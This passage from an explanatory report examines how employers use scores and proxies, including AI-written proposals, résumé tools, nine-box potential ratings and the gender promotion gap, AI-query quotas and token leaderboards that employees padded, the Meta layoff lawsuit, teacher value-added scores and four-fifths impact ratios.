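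In the model, employers got less able workers for two main reasons. Visible facts about workers explained only about 3% of the variation in their ability, so employers had little else to judge them by. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when price mattered more. Average pay fell by 5%, which more than made up for the loss of ability and left employers slightly better off.

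Nobody has observed these changes in who gets hired. Galdin and Silbert inferred workers' ability from their effort and prices. Their simulation assumes that written proposals carry no information, although in the data the value employers placed on tailoring had fallen by only about two-fifths by mid-2024. It also assumes that employers adopt no new way to judge applicants, such as a short paid trial. The direction of the effect is plausible for any employer that relied heavily on cover letters, but the percentages apply to a market for small coding jobs.

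### Software that corrects a résumé

Help with writing can also make an application more informative. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) tests two explanations of why employers favour well-written résumés. On the *signalling view*, good writing is evidence of ability, so employers who hire people with software-improved résumés should be disappointed. On the *clarity view*, good writing makes it easier to see what an applicant can do, so better writing should lead to more hires without disappointing employers.

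In an experiment on a large online labour market in June and July 2021, van Inwegen (now Wiles), Munyikwa and Horton (2023) randomly gave about half of 480,948 new jobseekers a tool that underlined mistakes in their profiles and suggested corrections. Among people who completed a profile and got the platform's approval, about 3.3% of those with the tool found work in their first month, compared with 3.1% of those without it, a relative increase of 8% with a margin of error from 3% to 13%. Employers gave workers in both groups an average rating of 8.8 out of 10.

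The equal ratings support the clarity view, but less strongly than they may appear to. The extra hires were only about 7% of those hired in the assisted group, so even if employers had rated them a full point lower, the group's average would have dropped by just 0.07, which is within the margin of error. Van Inwegen and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting extra hires who were 0.2 standard deviations worse, which looks optimistic for the same reason. Their better evidence is that employers were not getting these workers at lower wages. Workers with the tool earned 8.4% more an hour in the working paper and 10% more in the published version, although this compares only people who found jobs.

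Wiles and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Galdin and Silbert because the two kinds of software did different things. The 2021 tool corrected text the jobseeker had written, and helped the weakest spellers most. More than 80% of the jobseekers lived in countries where English is not the native language, so many of the mistakes it removed were probably weak evidence of their skill at design or programming. The Freelancer.com tool wrote the whole proposal, including the evidence that someone had read the job post. Galdin and Silbert also found that, before ChatGPT, employers there paid for tailoring but showed no clear willingness to pay for general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone, so correcting those would have removed little of the signal.

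Generative tools may not bring the same benefit. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, cite a later experiment by Wiles and Horton that gave generative AI to both employers and workers. The number of applications rose, but the matching of people to jobs did not improve.

### What applicants believe an AI rewards

Even when a screening rule is secret, applicants can guess what it rewards and adapt. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) investigated how people present themselves when they know that an AI will assess them. Klesse's employer, Rotterdam School of Management (2025), reports that they try to appear more analytical and less intuitive than they would for a human recruiter, because they believe that AI values analysis most. The researchers' 2026 article in *Harvard Business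 Review*, which reports more than 13,000 participants, adds that people also play down empathy and creativity.

The researchers had predicted this because people commonly believe that machines are purely rational and lack emotional intelligence, according to PsyPost's report on the research (2026). That belief may be wrong about any particular tool. If the retailer's software gives marks for patience with an upset caller, an applicant who tries to sound analytical hides the quality that would have raised her score. In *Strategic Classification*, the employer can allow for applicants' responses because both sides know the rule. Here the employer would need to know what applicants think the rule is, and their guesses may differ.

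The University of St. Gallen, where Goergen and de Bellis work, warns that organisations may favour people who present themselves in an "AI-friendly" way over those who suit the job. That would happen if the software rewarded an analytical manner and some applicants were better than others at adopting it. If all applicants shifted towards it by the same amount, their ranking would not change, but the employer would learn less about their empathy.

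Disclosure laws could make the effect more common. Goergen and colleagues point out that new legislation requires organisations to tell people when they use AI for assessment. If a notice mentions only the AI, applicants have to guess what the assessment measures. An employer could add, for example, that the test assesses how applicants deal with customers, which would correct a mistaken guess without revealing which answers score well.

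## Promotion scores and the prediction of future performance

An employer knows far more about its own staff than about applicants, but most of what it knows concerns the jobs they already do. A retailer may have two years of call times, customer ratings and sales for someone on its customer-service team. To decide whether to make her a team leader, it needs to know whether she could train new staff, plan shifts and deal with a colleague who keeps arriving late, but she may never have done any of these things at work. Even a perfectly accurate score for her current job would only be a proxy for her performance as a team leader.

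The purposes of promotion are to put people in jobs that suit them and to reward past work, which gives their colleagues a reason to try hard. An employer that ranks candidates by a single score has to trade one purpose against the other, even if it doesn't realize it.

### What sales records predict about managers

Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull's satirical book *The Peter Principle* (1969) proposed that people rise through an organisation until they reach a job they do badly. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested the more exact claim that firms promote people who excel in their current jobs at the expense of those who would make the best managers. The data, from a company whose software calculates salespeople's pay, covered 131 US firms between 2005 and 2011. Of the 38,843 salespeople in the data, 1,553 became managers. Most of the salespeople sold expensive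 products to other businesses, which is quite different from working in a shop.

Better sellers were more likely to be promoted. In an average month, 0.23% of salespeople moved into management, and those with twice the sales of a colleague were 32% more likely to do so. A twofold difference was modest, since a salesperson at the 75th percentile of a firm sold about 11 times as much as one at the 25th. Ranking first in the team added 0.66 percentage points to the monthly chance of promotion, even after controlling for sales.

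Benson and colleagues judged new managers by comparing how much the same salespeople sold under different managers, so that no manager got credit for inheriting a strong team. Subordinates sold about 6% less under managers who had sold twice as much before promotion, with a margin of error from 12% less to no difference. Past sales alone accounted for under 2% of the variation in managers' results. The evidence that past sales were a poor guide to managing is therefore stronger than the evidence that good sellers make bad managers.

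This comparison includes only people who were promoted. A firm that promoted a weak seller had presumably noticed some other strength, so these managers may have done well even if most weak sellers would not. The researchers therefore looked at months when a firm promoted unusually many people elsewhere in the business, because some salespeople who would otherwise have just missed promotion became managers in those months. If the firm required the same managerial promise from everyone, these borderline managers should have performed about equally well, regardless of how much they had sold.

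Among borderline managers, those from the bottom third of sellers got the best results and those from the top third got the worst. The estimates imply that subordinates sold about three times as much under managers from the bottom third as under those from the top third, which is hard to believe. Monthly sales vary so much that any measure of managers based on them is noisy, so the order of the groups is more credible than the size of the gap.

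Luck in past sales, the regressional form of Goodhart's law, does not explain this pattern. If luck were the only factor, the top sellers would still be the best managers on average, though by a smaller margin. Here, higher past sales predicted worse performance as a manager.

A more promising predictor in the same records was the number of colleagues with whom a salesperson shared credit for an order. Salespeople with more collaborators tended to get better results as managers, but they were less likely to be promoted than others with equal sales. The link to managerial results was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at borderline promotions, and they call this evidence suggestive.

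### A mistake or a deliberate trade-off

Benson and colleagues estimate that subordinates' sales would have been about 30% higher if each promotion had gone to the team member predicted to perform best as a manager, and about 12% higher if it had gone to a randomly chosen team-mate among those passed over.

The researchers warn against concluding that the firms had written a bad rule. The 30% figure excludes the effect that the prospect of promotion has on everyone who hopes for it. If people sell more because the top seller becomes the manager, a firm may knowingly accept worse managers in exchange for the extra sales. The rule would then be a deliberate trade-off, not a specification failure, and judging it only by managers' results would be omitted-payoff bias.

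Several findings fit this explanation. Firms with larger teams, where a bad manager does more damage, gave less weight to sales. Doubling average team size weakened the link between sales and promotion by almost 30%. Firms that paid more of their salaries as commission also gave sales less weight, perhaps because they already had a way to reward selling. Firms also risked losing the strong sellers they passed over. When a team-mate with lower sales won promotion, the people who had outsold that team-mate were 23 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar colleagues to be with the firm a year later.

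Sales are also hard to fake. If firms began to promote people for collaborating, salespeople could put each other's names on orders, and the number of collaborators might no longer predict future performance.

None of this shows that the firms balanced the trade-off well, even if they were aware of it. Their promotions would be justified only if the incentive were worth at least 30% of sales, and the study does not measure the incentive's value directly. Passed-over salespeople who stayed sold less for about three months, but the drop had faded by the sixth month. The subordinates, who have no say in the matter, are also harmed, because they work for a worse manager and may earn less commission.

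Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model suggests that firms should reward sales with pay and choose managers on other evidence. This may only partly work. These salespeople already earned large commissions, yet firms still favoured top sellers for promotion, possibly because a manager's title gives status that money does not.

### How the nine-box grid works

Many large employers try to separate past performance from future prospects by asking supervisors for two ratings. The *nine-box grid* is a three-by-three table in which one side records how well an employee has performed and the other records *potential*, a forecast of what that person could contribute in future. *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) describes how a large North American retail chain used the grid.

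Each year supervisors at the chain gave every employee on the management track two ratings from 1 to 3, one for performance and one for potential. The performance rating was based on results such as sales targets or losses from theft. Managers in each district then met to make sure they were applying similar standards, but they rarely changed a rating. When a job opened, the manager filling it often asked HR for a list of people with strong ratings. Employees never saw their ratings. Widely used HR software, including Workday and SAP, now contains the grid and lets HR staff sort candidates by potential.

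The grid has no formula for trading potential against performance, as a weighted scorecard does, but the chain's promotion rates show how much each one counted. The table gives the percentage of men and women in each cell who were promoted in a year, from the 2025 *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*. The chain reserved the top left cell for new employees.

| | Low performance | Medium performance | High performance |
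|---|---|---|---|
| High potential | New employees | Men 21, women 25 | Men 35, women 33 |
| Medium potential | Men 7, women 4 | Men 17, women 15 | Men 25, women 25 |
| Low potential | Men 3, women 3 | Men 9, women 8 | Men 8, women 6 |

Medium performers with high potential ratings were far more likely to be promoted than top performers with low potential ratings. Among employees with low potential ratings, top performers were slightly less likely to be promoted than medium performers. Across the whole chain, a potential rating of 3 instead of 2 was associated with an annual promotion rate 9.0 percentage points higher, compared with 3.2 points for the same step in performance. In Rudner and Toner's terms, the revealed specification weighted a supervisor's forecast almost three times as heavily as the employee's results.

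Supervisors had little guidance on what they were forecasting. "Potential" could mean doing the present job better next year or running a district in ten years, and the same employee might deserve a 3 under one definition and a 1 under the other.

### Women's potential ratings and their later performance

The retail study covers 29,809 employees between 2011 and 2015, of whom 41% were women. Women were 7% more likely than men to get the top mark for performance but 28% less likely to get the top mark for potential. The group rated high on performance and low on potential included 16% of the women and 12% of the men. Each year 11.0% of women and 12.6% of men were promoted, a gap of 1.64 percentage points.

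Benson and colleagues calculate that this gap would have been 0.90 points (55%) smaller if women had received the same potential ratings as men and each rating had kept its usual effect on promotion. Women's better performance ratings narrowed the gap by 0.16 points. These figures come from a statistical breakdown of the gap, not an experiment, and they depend on which employees the researchers compare. When they compared men and women with similar performance ratings, age, length of service, race and location, potential ratings explained 33% of the gap.

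Most promotions did not require a move to another state. For these, the gap between men and women was fairly small, and potential ratings explained 77% of it. Women were 62% less likely than men to get a promotion that did require a move, but potential ratings explained only 12% of that difference. Family circumstances may have played a larger part there.

Women's later performance did not justify their lower potential ratings. A year after men and women had received the same two marks, the women's performance marks were higher by an average of 0.033 on the three-point scale, as though three more women in every 100 had moved up a grade. The same pattern appeared among people who had just been promoted. Even so, supervisors again rated the women's potential lower than that of men who had started with the same marks, by 0.048.

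*Stereotypes hold women back* (2021), an opinion column in The Japan Times, noted that critics could challenge the study's conclusions on the size of the effect or on their interpretation. The advantage of 0.033 is small, but employees with medium potential outperformed those with low potential by only 0.091 a year later. The ratings therefore missed an advantage more than a third as large as the one they were supposed to detect. Small errors can also accumulate when supervisors repeat them every year and at every level. Women made up 56% of the chain's entry-level shop workers, 48% of department managers, 35% of store managers and 14% of district managers, though the study does not show how much of that decline the ratings caused.

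Interpretation is the harder problem, because performance marks are opinions too. If supervisors inflated women's marks to encourage them or to make up for low potential ratings, the women's later success would prove little. Encouragement is an unlikely motive, since employees never saw the marks. Sales figures also provide some objective evidence. Among the 1,062 employees with both nine-box ratings and sales figures, women sold nearly a tenth more per hour relative to their goals, but still received lower marks for potential. This group was small and probably unusual, because most people on the management track had no individual sales figures.

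Women were also less likely than men to quit the chain. They took about 0.05 months more leave a year, but supervisors would have had to expect four extra months of leave to justify the gap in potential ratings.

The researchers also say that among employees promoted at the margin, women did better than men, which would mean that the chain demanded more of women. This evidence is less certain, because neither of the estimates in the appendix was reliably different from zero. The estimated effect of a borderline promotion on the next performance mark was +0.034 for women and −0.018 for men.

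The study uses performance in the following year as its measure of an employee's actual potential, so it cannot show what happens over a longer period. If a supervisor was trying to identify future executives, five years of data cannot test that forecast. The employer could make such ratings testable by stating which job and how many years they refer to.

### Ratings that serve a second purpose

Supervisors also seem to have used potential marks to keep employees who might leave. The chain rated how likely each employee was to leave, and those at high risk received higher potential marks the following year than others with the same current ratings, although they did not perform any better. Men were more likely than women to quit after being passed over for promotion, so supervisors may have given men higher marks partly to keep them.

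An employer might reasonably promote people to stop them leaving, just as a sales firm might promote its top seller to motivate the rest. But a potential rating that partly reflects the risk of losing someone is not purely a forecast of performance, and an HR manager who sorts employees by potential cannot tell whose ratings were raised for that reason. Allowing for the risk of leaving reduced the gap between men's and women's potential ratings by only about 14%. The summary that accompanies the published data, *Data and Code for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025), names stereotyping as the other main mechanism, but the evidence for it is less direct. In the 2022 paper, the gap in ratings was wider in counties where fewer women held management jobs, a result that Benson and colleagues call only suggestive.

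Potential ratings did help to predict performance. Benson and colleagues estimate that promoting people without regard to potential or gender would nearly close the promotion gap, but the people promoted would perform worse on average. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would close the gap and improve expected performance, but supervisors who knew about the adjustment might start giving women lower ratings to offset it.

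A model trained to predict the chain's potential ratings would learn the supervisors' errors. So would a model trained on past promotions, because those depended heavily on the ratings. Performance in the higher job would be a better target, but the data would cover only people the chain had promoted (the selective labels problem). People made the decisions in both studies, so the results are evidence about the records a model might learn from, not about how well promotion software works.

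### Feeling overlooked and being overlooked

Someone who loses a promotion to a colleague with worse figures may well believe that the employer ignored her record, or that a score left out the circumstances behind it. The salespeople who quit after a weaker seller became manager may have believed this, although some probably left for good offers elsewhere. Their belief would not show that the firm chose badly, since the sales study suggests that the weaker seller was often the better choice.

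By contrast, the women at the retail chain never saw their ratings and so could not object to them, but their later performance suggests that the ratings were too low.

To establish that a promotion score wrongly ignored a fact, an employer has to show that including the fact would have improved the prediction and that the decision took no account of it. The sales firms' data on collaboration come close to showing both. Their software recorded how many colleagues each person worked with. At equal sales, people with more collaborators were less likely to be promoted, but those who were promoted tended to manage better. The evidence that they managed better is uncertain because the difference was not statistically reliable among borderline promotions. An employer can use an employee's complaint to identify which fact to examine, but still has to compare that fact with how people performed after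 promotion.

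## Activity measures, quotas and dismissal

Sales figures and supervisors' ratings are at least meant to measure the results of someone's work. Many employers also count activity, such as keystrokes, calls or messages to an AI assistant, because results can take months to appear and are hard to trace to one person. But activity is much easier to fake, since anyone can type another question into a chatbot without needing a customer, as a salesperson does to record a sale.

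### A quota of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a large medical-device company in China that gave its non-production staff an AI assistant in March 2025. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to put together a customer profile and a pitch in about 10 minutes, while a manual search took 40 to 60 minutes, but only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

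On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered about 5,000 employees to each submit at least 200 queries a month to the assistant. The company formally warned employees the first time they missed the quota and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% of employees had used the assistant at least once. The order presumably caused much of that increase, but it applied to every branch at the same time, so nobody can say how many people would have started anyway.

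Those who did use the assistant aimed to meet the quota. Counting each active employee once a month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Each working day early in the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few working days accounted for 7–8%. The researchers, who had the text of every query, classed 31% as repeated, personal or off-task.

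The true share of padding was probably higher. A query counted as repeated only if it exactly matched one that the same employee had already submitted that month, so repeats with even one word changed were not counted. A language model classified queries as work-related or not, and its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. But neither check could identify an employee who asked a sensible question about a product and ignored the answer. Some exact repeats may have been honest second attempts, though these would be unlikely to cluster before the deadline.

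### What happened when the quota fell to 100

In July the company halved the quota because branches complained that 200 queries took too much time. Headquarters had not looked at what employees were asking in their queries. It announced the change in a memo, not a formal notice, and some branches treated the new quota as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, 8 switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December.

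This confusion allowed Gong and colleagues to estimate what the lower quota did. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change at branches that switched with the change over the same months at branches that had not. Suppose average queries fall from 100 to 75 at one branch after it switches, and rise from 100 to 104 at another that keeps the old quota. The estimated effect is −25 − 4 = −29. The full model covers all the branches at once:

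queries = employee's usual level + effect of the month + β × (1 if the branch has switched, otherwise 0) + error

The first term removes lasting differences between people, and the second removes anything that affected the whole company in a given month. β is then the estimated effect of the lower quota.

| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
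| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Non-repeated, work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about +1% to +15% |

Total queries fell by 30% of the average, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. Some padding continued, with monthly counts now clustered at 100 instead of 200 and 18% of queries still repeated or off-task. But the share of active employees who went well past the quota rose from a twentieth to a quarter. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would suggest, the company had weakened an incentive instead of adding a second measure.

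The small change in work-related queries is the least certain of these results. The range includes a loss of 14 a month, more than a fifth of what employees at the switching branches had been submitting. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend over time, the estimated loss grew to 8.7 a month, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for 73% of the total fall.

The average also combines two opposite changes. Employees who had come close to 200 in at least one month cut 59 queries, about 20 of which were non-repeated and work-related. Everyone else submitted about 13 fewer poor queries and 14 more work-related ones. The 20 lost queries may have been useful or just padding that looked like work. The study does not show what employees did with the answers, so it is unclear which.

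The method assumes that the branches that switched would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest, and there is good evidence for this. The two groups did not diverge in the months before a switch, and neither staff numbers nor earlier AI use predicted when a branch would change. When the researchers shuffled the switching dates at random 1,000 times, the estimates centred on zero. News of the lower quota seems not to have spread much, since many employees at the other branches kept stopping near 200.

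However, 42 branches are too few for these tests to rule out much. Employees at the switching branches had averaged 88 queries a month before the change, compared with 67 at the others, and the tests could not distinguish this gap from chance. The method removes any constant gap. But a local HR team that acted quickly on a memo might also have changed something else in the same month, and the estimated effect of the quota would then include the effect of that other change.

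This matters most for sales, which the researchers could observe for more than 500 people in eight branches. The rise did not depend on any one branch, but it is surprisingly large. In the same data, each extra repeated or off-task query was associated with a fall of about 0.025% in that person's sales. Sales staff cut about 28 such queries a month, which would correspond to a rise of only 0.7%. Either the true effect is near the bottom of the range, or most of it came from changes that a count of poor queries does not measure. Gong and colleagues suggest that staff had more time, used the assistant for better purposes and no longer rushed at the end of the month, but say they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

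The study compares two quotas, so it does not show that 100 was the right number or that the company still needed a quota once most people had tried the tool.

### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

A leaderboard can lead employees to pad their activity even without fines. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* describes "Claudeonomics", a ranking that one Meta employee built on the company intranet. It covered more than 85,000 people and counted *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Heavy users earned titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals.

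A ranking is worse than a quota in one respect, because there is no number at which padding stops helping the employee. The medical-device company's employees stopped soon after 200 queries because further queries earned them nothing, but a rival can always overtake someone on a leaderboard. The extra padding also costs the employer more, because every token has a price.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and its internal leaderboards ranked them by how many tokens they used. Some employees used an in-house agent tool to automate unnecessary tasks, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which draws on the Financial Times. Amazon then closed its leaderboard. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) dates the closure to May, but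 Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, describes the ranking as still running in June. Amazon said the dashboard was a trial version and had never been a formal or approved tool.

Officially, the numbers did not count in Amazon's performance reviews, but one employee told the Financial Times that "managers are looking at it." Both accounts could be true, because a manager can remember a number that the company leaves off the review form. Employees respond to what they think their manager sees, much as applicants respond to what they think an AI rewards.

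In October 2026 Amazon published a revised guideline for its software engineers, together with a memo. Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’* reports that the company had circulated the memo internally in September. The memo calls token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets raises costs and complexity. If AI does not help with someone's work, it says, "that is a finding, not a failing." But it also says it is appropriate for engineers to use the same metrics, with care and judgement, when they think about their careers. Tilo points out that the memo does not say whether the numbers are used in formal reviews or promotion decisions.

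Amazon defends the metrics by saying they have correlated well with results. That may be right, but the teams that adopted AI first may already have been the strongest, in which case pushing other teams to use more tokens would not make them as productive. The correlation could also weaken as more people try to raise their numbers.

The memo's advice to managers is more promising. They should look at the teams in the bottom tenth for AI use to find out why AI is not helping them, and at the top tenth to check whether they also deliver more. Managers who do this use the count to decide where to ask questions. But some teams will always be in the bottom tenth, however much everyone uses AI, and their engineers may still pad their numbers if they expect hostile questions.

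### The lawsuit over layoffs at Meta

In 2026 Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 employees who had taken protected leave sued the company in federal court in California. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* reports their central claim that Meta used activity monitoring, dashboards of AI token use and algorithmically assisted performance rankings to help choose whom to lay off. The complaint alleges that many of these scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on medical or family leave, or someone whose disability reduces their output. The employees also argue that such scoring burdens women more than men, because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave.

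Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

A score could have the alleged effect without containing any rule about leave. In an invented example, two employees do the same job, and one of them, Leila, takes four months of parental leave during the year.

| | Months worked | Tasks completed | Per calendar month | Per month worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
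| Leila | 8 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
| Tom | 12 | 60 | 5 | 5 |

Tom has the higher output per calendar month, although Leila produces more per month worked. Both figures are accurate. An employer who dismisses whoever has the lower output per calendar month will dismiss Leila, the faster worker. At these speeds, any leave longer than two months puts her behind Tom on that measure.

Dividing by months worked corrects this example but not every case. Someone who was away for the whole period has no months to divide by, so the employer would have to use an earlier period. Someone who has just returned may spend weeks rebuilding a list of clients. The lawsuit also covers employees who worked all year with a disability that slowed them down, and the correction does not help them.

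If the allegations are true, this was a specification failure if nobody at Meta thought about leave, but the harm was closer to intended if managers knew and kept the scores anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta accused of using AI to pick employees with medical conditions* reports that the employees want an independent audit of the selection process, which could help settle the question. The 26 cases alone cannot show that leave counted against people, because a company that lays off a tenth of its staff without regard to leave will still lay off about 200 of every 2,000 people who took it. Someone would have to compare the layoff rates of employees who took leave and those who did not.

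### Meta's account and the court's first ruling

On 17 July the judge, William Orrick, refused to halt the layoffs while the claims went to arbitration, the private process that the employees' contracts require for most disputes. He reasoned that an arbitrator could later restore lost pay, stock and insurance, according to Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs*. But because four people on company-sponsored visas could lose the right to stay in the country, he ordered Meta to explain why it had chosen them.

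The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. Orrick said of the employees, "They were not in the rooms where it happened," according to a Reuters report published by Inside Retail as *What hurdles do workers face in AI layoff lawsuits?* They had no evidence to rebut Meta's account, so he accepted it for the time being. He said he might reconsider if they found evidence that Meta had used AI improperly, and scheduled a hearing for 24 August on a longer-lasting order.

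IBTimes UK's *How Meta Chose Workers for Layoffs* describes a sworn declaration in which an HR director gave Meta's explanation for the four visa holders. According to the declaration, business leaders chose the parts of the company to cut, grouped employees by level and role, and fixed the selection criteria before assessing anyone. The criteria could include past performance ratings, tenure, location, skills and the size of a manager's team, and managers could not depart from them. Meta's activity-monitoring tool launched on 22 April, after selection had begun.

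Even on this account, Meta used a specification, because criteria that managers must follow work like a knockout filter, whoever applies them. One of the four was rated as meeting expectations but lost the job because Meta had decided to keep people at that level who had stronger past ratings. Any fault in those ratings would have carried over directly into the layoff decision.

According to the declaration, the managers who made the selections did not know who had taken leave. This would have prevented them from deliberately targeting anyone for taking leave, but also from noticing that a rating was low because the employee had been away for four months. An employer who hides leave from the managers making the decision therefore needs someone else to correct the ratings first.

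Whether Meta's ratings needed that correction is still in dispute. Meta has denied using employees' AI usage to choose whom to lay off or to conduct performance reviews. IBTimes UK notes that the declaration does not state whether employees' use of AI tools affected their ratings. Some plaintiffs say they received a lower review after taking medical leave.

### Teachers' scores in Houston and Washington

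Some American school districts have openly tied dismissal to a calculated score, and two of them gained very different reputations. Houston used a disputed *value-added score*, which estimates how much a teacher raised pupils' test results. A model predicts each pupil's result from earlier results, and the teacher's score depends on how far the class scores above or below the prediction. If the model predicts an average of 60 and the class averages 63, the teacher is credited with adding 3 points. The score omits whatever the tests do not measure, and chance can easily affect it in a single class.

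A software company, SAS, calculated Houston's scores by a method it kept secret. Teachers sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal judge allowed one of their claims to go to trial, which was that the district had denied them due process because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. He rejected the argument that the scores were too poor a measure to use at all, since the Constitution required only a rational connection with a legitimate aim. The two sides settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of value-added scores they could not verify.

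The Houston ruling therefore resembles the Italian rulings on teachers' postings. The court ruled on secrecy and did not decide whether test results were the right thing to measure.

Washington DC's system, IMPACT, rated teachers on several kinds of evidence. Observers watched each teacher several times a year and scored the lessons against a published description of good teaching. Value-added scores counted only for the minority of teachers whose subjects and year groups had suitable tests. Teachers rated "minimally effective" two years in a row lost their jobs, and those with the highest ratings could earn large bonuses.

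*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2015) compared teachers who scored just below the cutoff for "effective" with those who scored just above it. A difference of a point or two is largely luck, so the two groups should have been almost equally good, but only those below the cutoff faced dismissal if they did no better the next year. More of the teachers facing dismissal left voluntarily, and those who stayed improved their scores more than teachers just above the cutoff did.

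This is better evidence than most employers have about their own ratings, but the improvement was in IMPACT scores, which the teachers were under pressure to raise. If the threatened teachers who left were those least able to improve, the average for the rest would rise without anyone teaching better. The comparison also applies only to teachers near the line. A later study by Adnot, Dee and colleagues (2017) offers some support, finding that pupils' test results tended to rise after low-rated teachers left.

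What teachers could do about a low score probably explains more of the difference than the use of several measures, because Houston observed lessons too. A Washington teacher could read what the observers had marked down and had a year to change it, and the easiest way to earn a better mark for an observed lesson may well be to teach a better lesson. A Houston teacher with a low value-added score did not know how SAS had calculated it or what would raise it. The medical-device company's employees knew exactly how to meet their quota, but the easiest way to do so had nothing to do with their work.

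The two cases are also less comparable than they look, because a court examined whether Houston's procedure was lawful, while two economists examined whether Washington's changed behaviour. On this evidence, Houston's scores may still have improved teaching, and IMPACT may have treated some dismissed teachers unfairly.

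## Fairness written as a number

A scoring system can meet its specification and still reject one group far more often than another. An employer who wants to prevent this can add a second specification, a numerical limit on how unequal the results may be. That limit is also a proxy, so it can omit things people care about, just as a sales target does.

In the United States the usual number is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the retailer's screening software passes 100 of 200 men and 76 of 200 women, the women's ratio is

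38% ÷ 50% = 0.76

Federal agencies adopted the *four-fifths guideline* in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that the procedure may put a group at a disadvantage. The retailer's ratio would have reached 0.80 if four more women had passed.

The guideline is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit. In small groups, a single person can decide the result. If five of ten men and four of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.80, but if only three women pass, it is 0.60. The ratio also compares pass rates, not rejection rates. A test that passes 98% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.92, although it rejects women five times as often as men.

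The ratio is practical because it requires only the number of people in each group who applied and the number who passed. It does not require knowing who would have done the job well, which employers never learn about the people they reject.

### Equal at one stage, unequal at the end

An impact ratio describes only the stage at which it is calculated. In this invented example, the software comfortably meets the guideline, but the interview stage that follows does not.

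| Stage | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the software | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Offered a job after interview | 100 of 500 | 54 of 450 | 0.60 |
| Offers as a share of applicants | 10% | 5.4% | 0.54 |

The vendor can truthfully advertise a ratio of 0.90 while a woman who applies has little more than half a man's chance of an offer. The overall ratio can also be low when every stage passes, because two stages with ratios of 0.80 give 0.64 overall. Neither calculation includes people who never saw the job advertisement.

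Adding employers together can hide a disparity too. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, mentions research from Stanford University which found that a tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out Black applicants. One way this could occur is through differences in where people apply:

| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio |
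|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 160 of 800 (20%) | 70 of 500 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 1.00 |

Black applicants do worse at both employers. The combined figures look equal only because more of the Black applicants applied to the employer that passes more people.

### Vendors that built to the guideline

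In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues examined what vendors of hiring assessments say publicly about bias. They found that some vendors had built the four-fifths guideline into model development. Such a vendor trains a model and calculates its impact ratios on test data. If a group falls below four-fifths, the vendor removes the inputs that contribute to the gap and retrains the model. These vendors use the threshold as a target, whereas regulators had used it to decide which procedures to examine more closely.

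This probably does some good, because few managers test their own habits in the same way. But a model can meet the target without being useful. Suppose a tool passes the most able 40% of men and a random 40% of women. Its impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. The women it passes will do worse at the job on average than the men, and a manager who looks at their results may conclude that women are less suited to it. An employer could find the cause only by checking the score's validity separately for men and women.

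The best-known audit of a vendor was of pymetrics, which sold an assessment based on short computer games. The company had an employer's successful staff play the games, then trained a model to recognise applicants who played like them. It was meant to release a model only if the model met the four-fifths guideline in testing. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the company's code and confirmed that it carried out this check as described.

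That is stronger evidence than a vendor's own assurance, though pymetrics paid for the audit and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. The auditors did not try to establish whether the games predict performance, or whether the employers who used them made equal offers. If an employer's "successful" staff were the ones their supervisors liked, a model could pass the audit and still select the wrong people.

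### Why measures of fairness conflict

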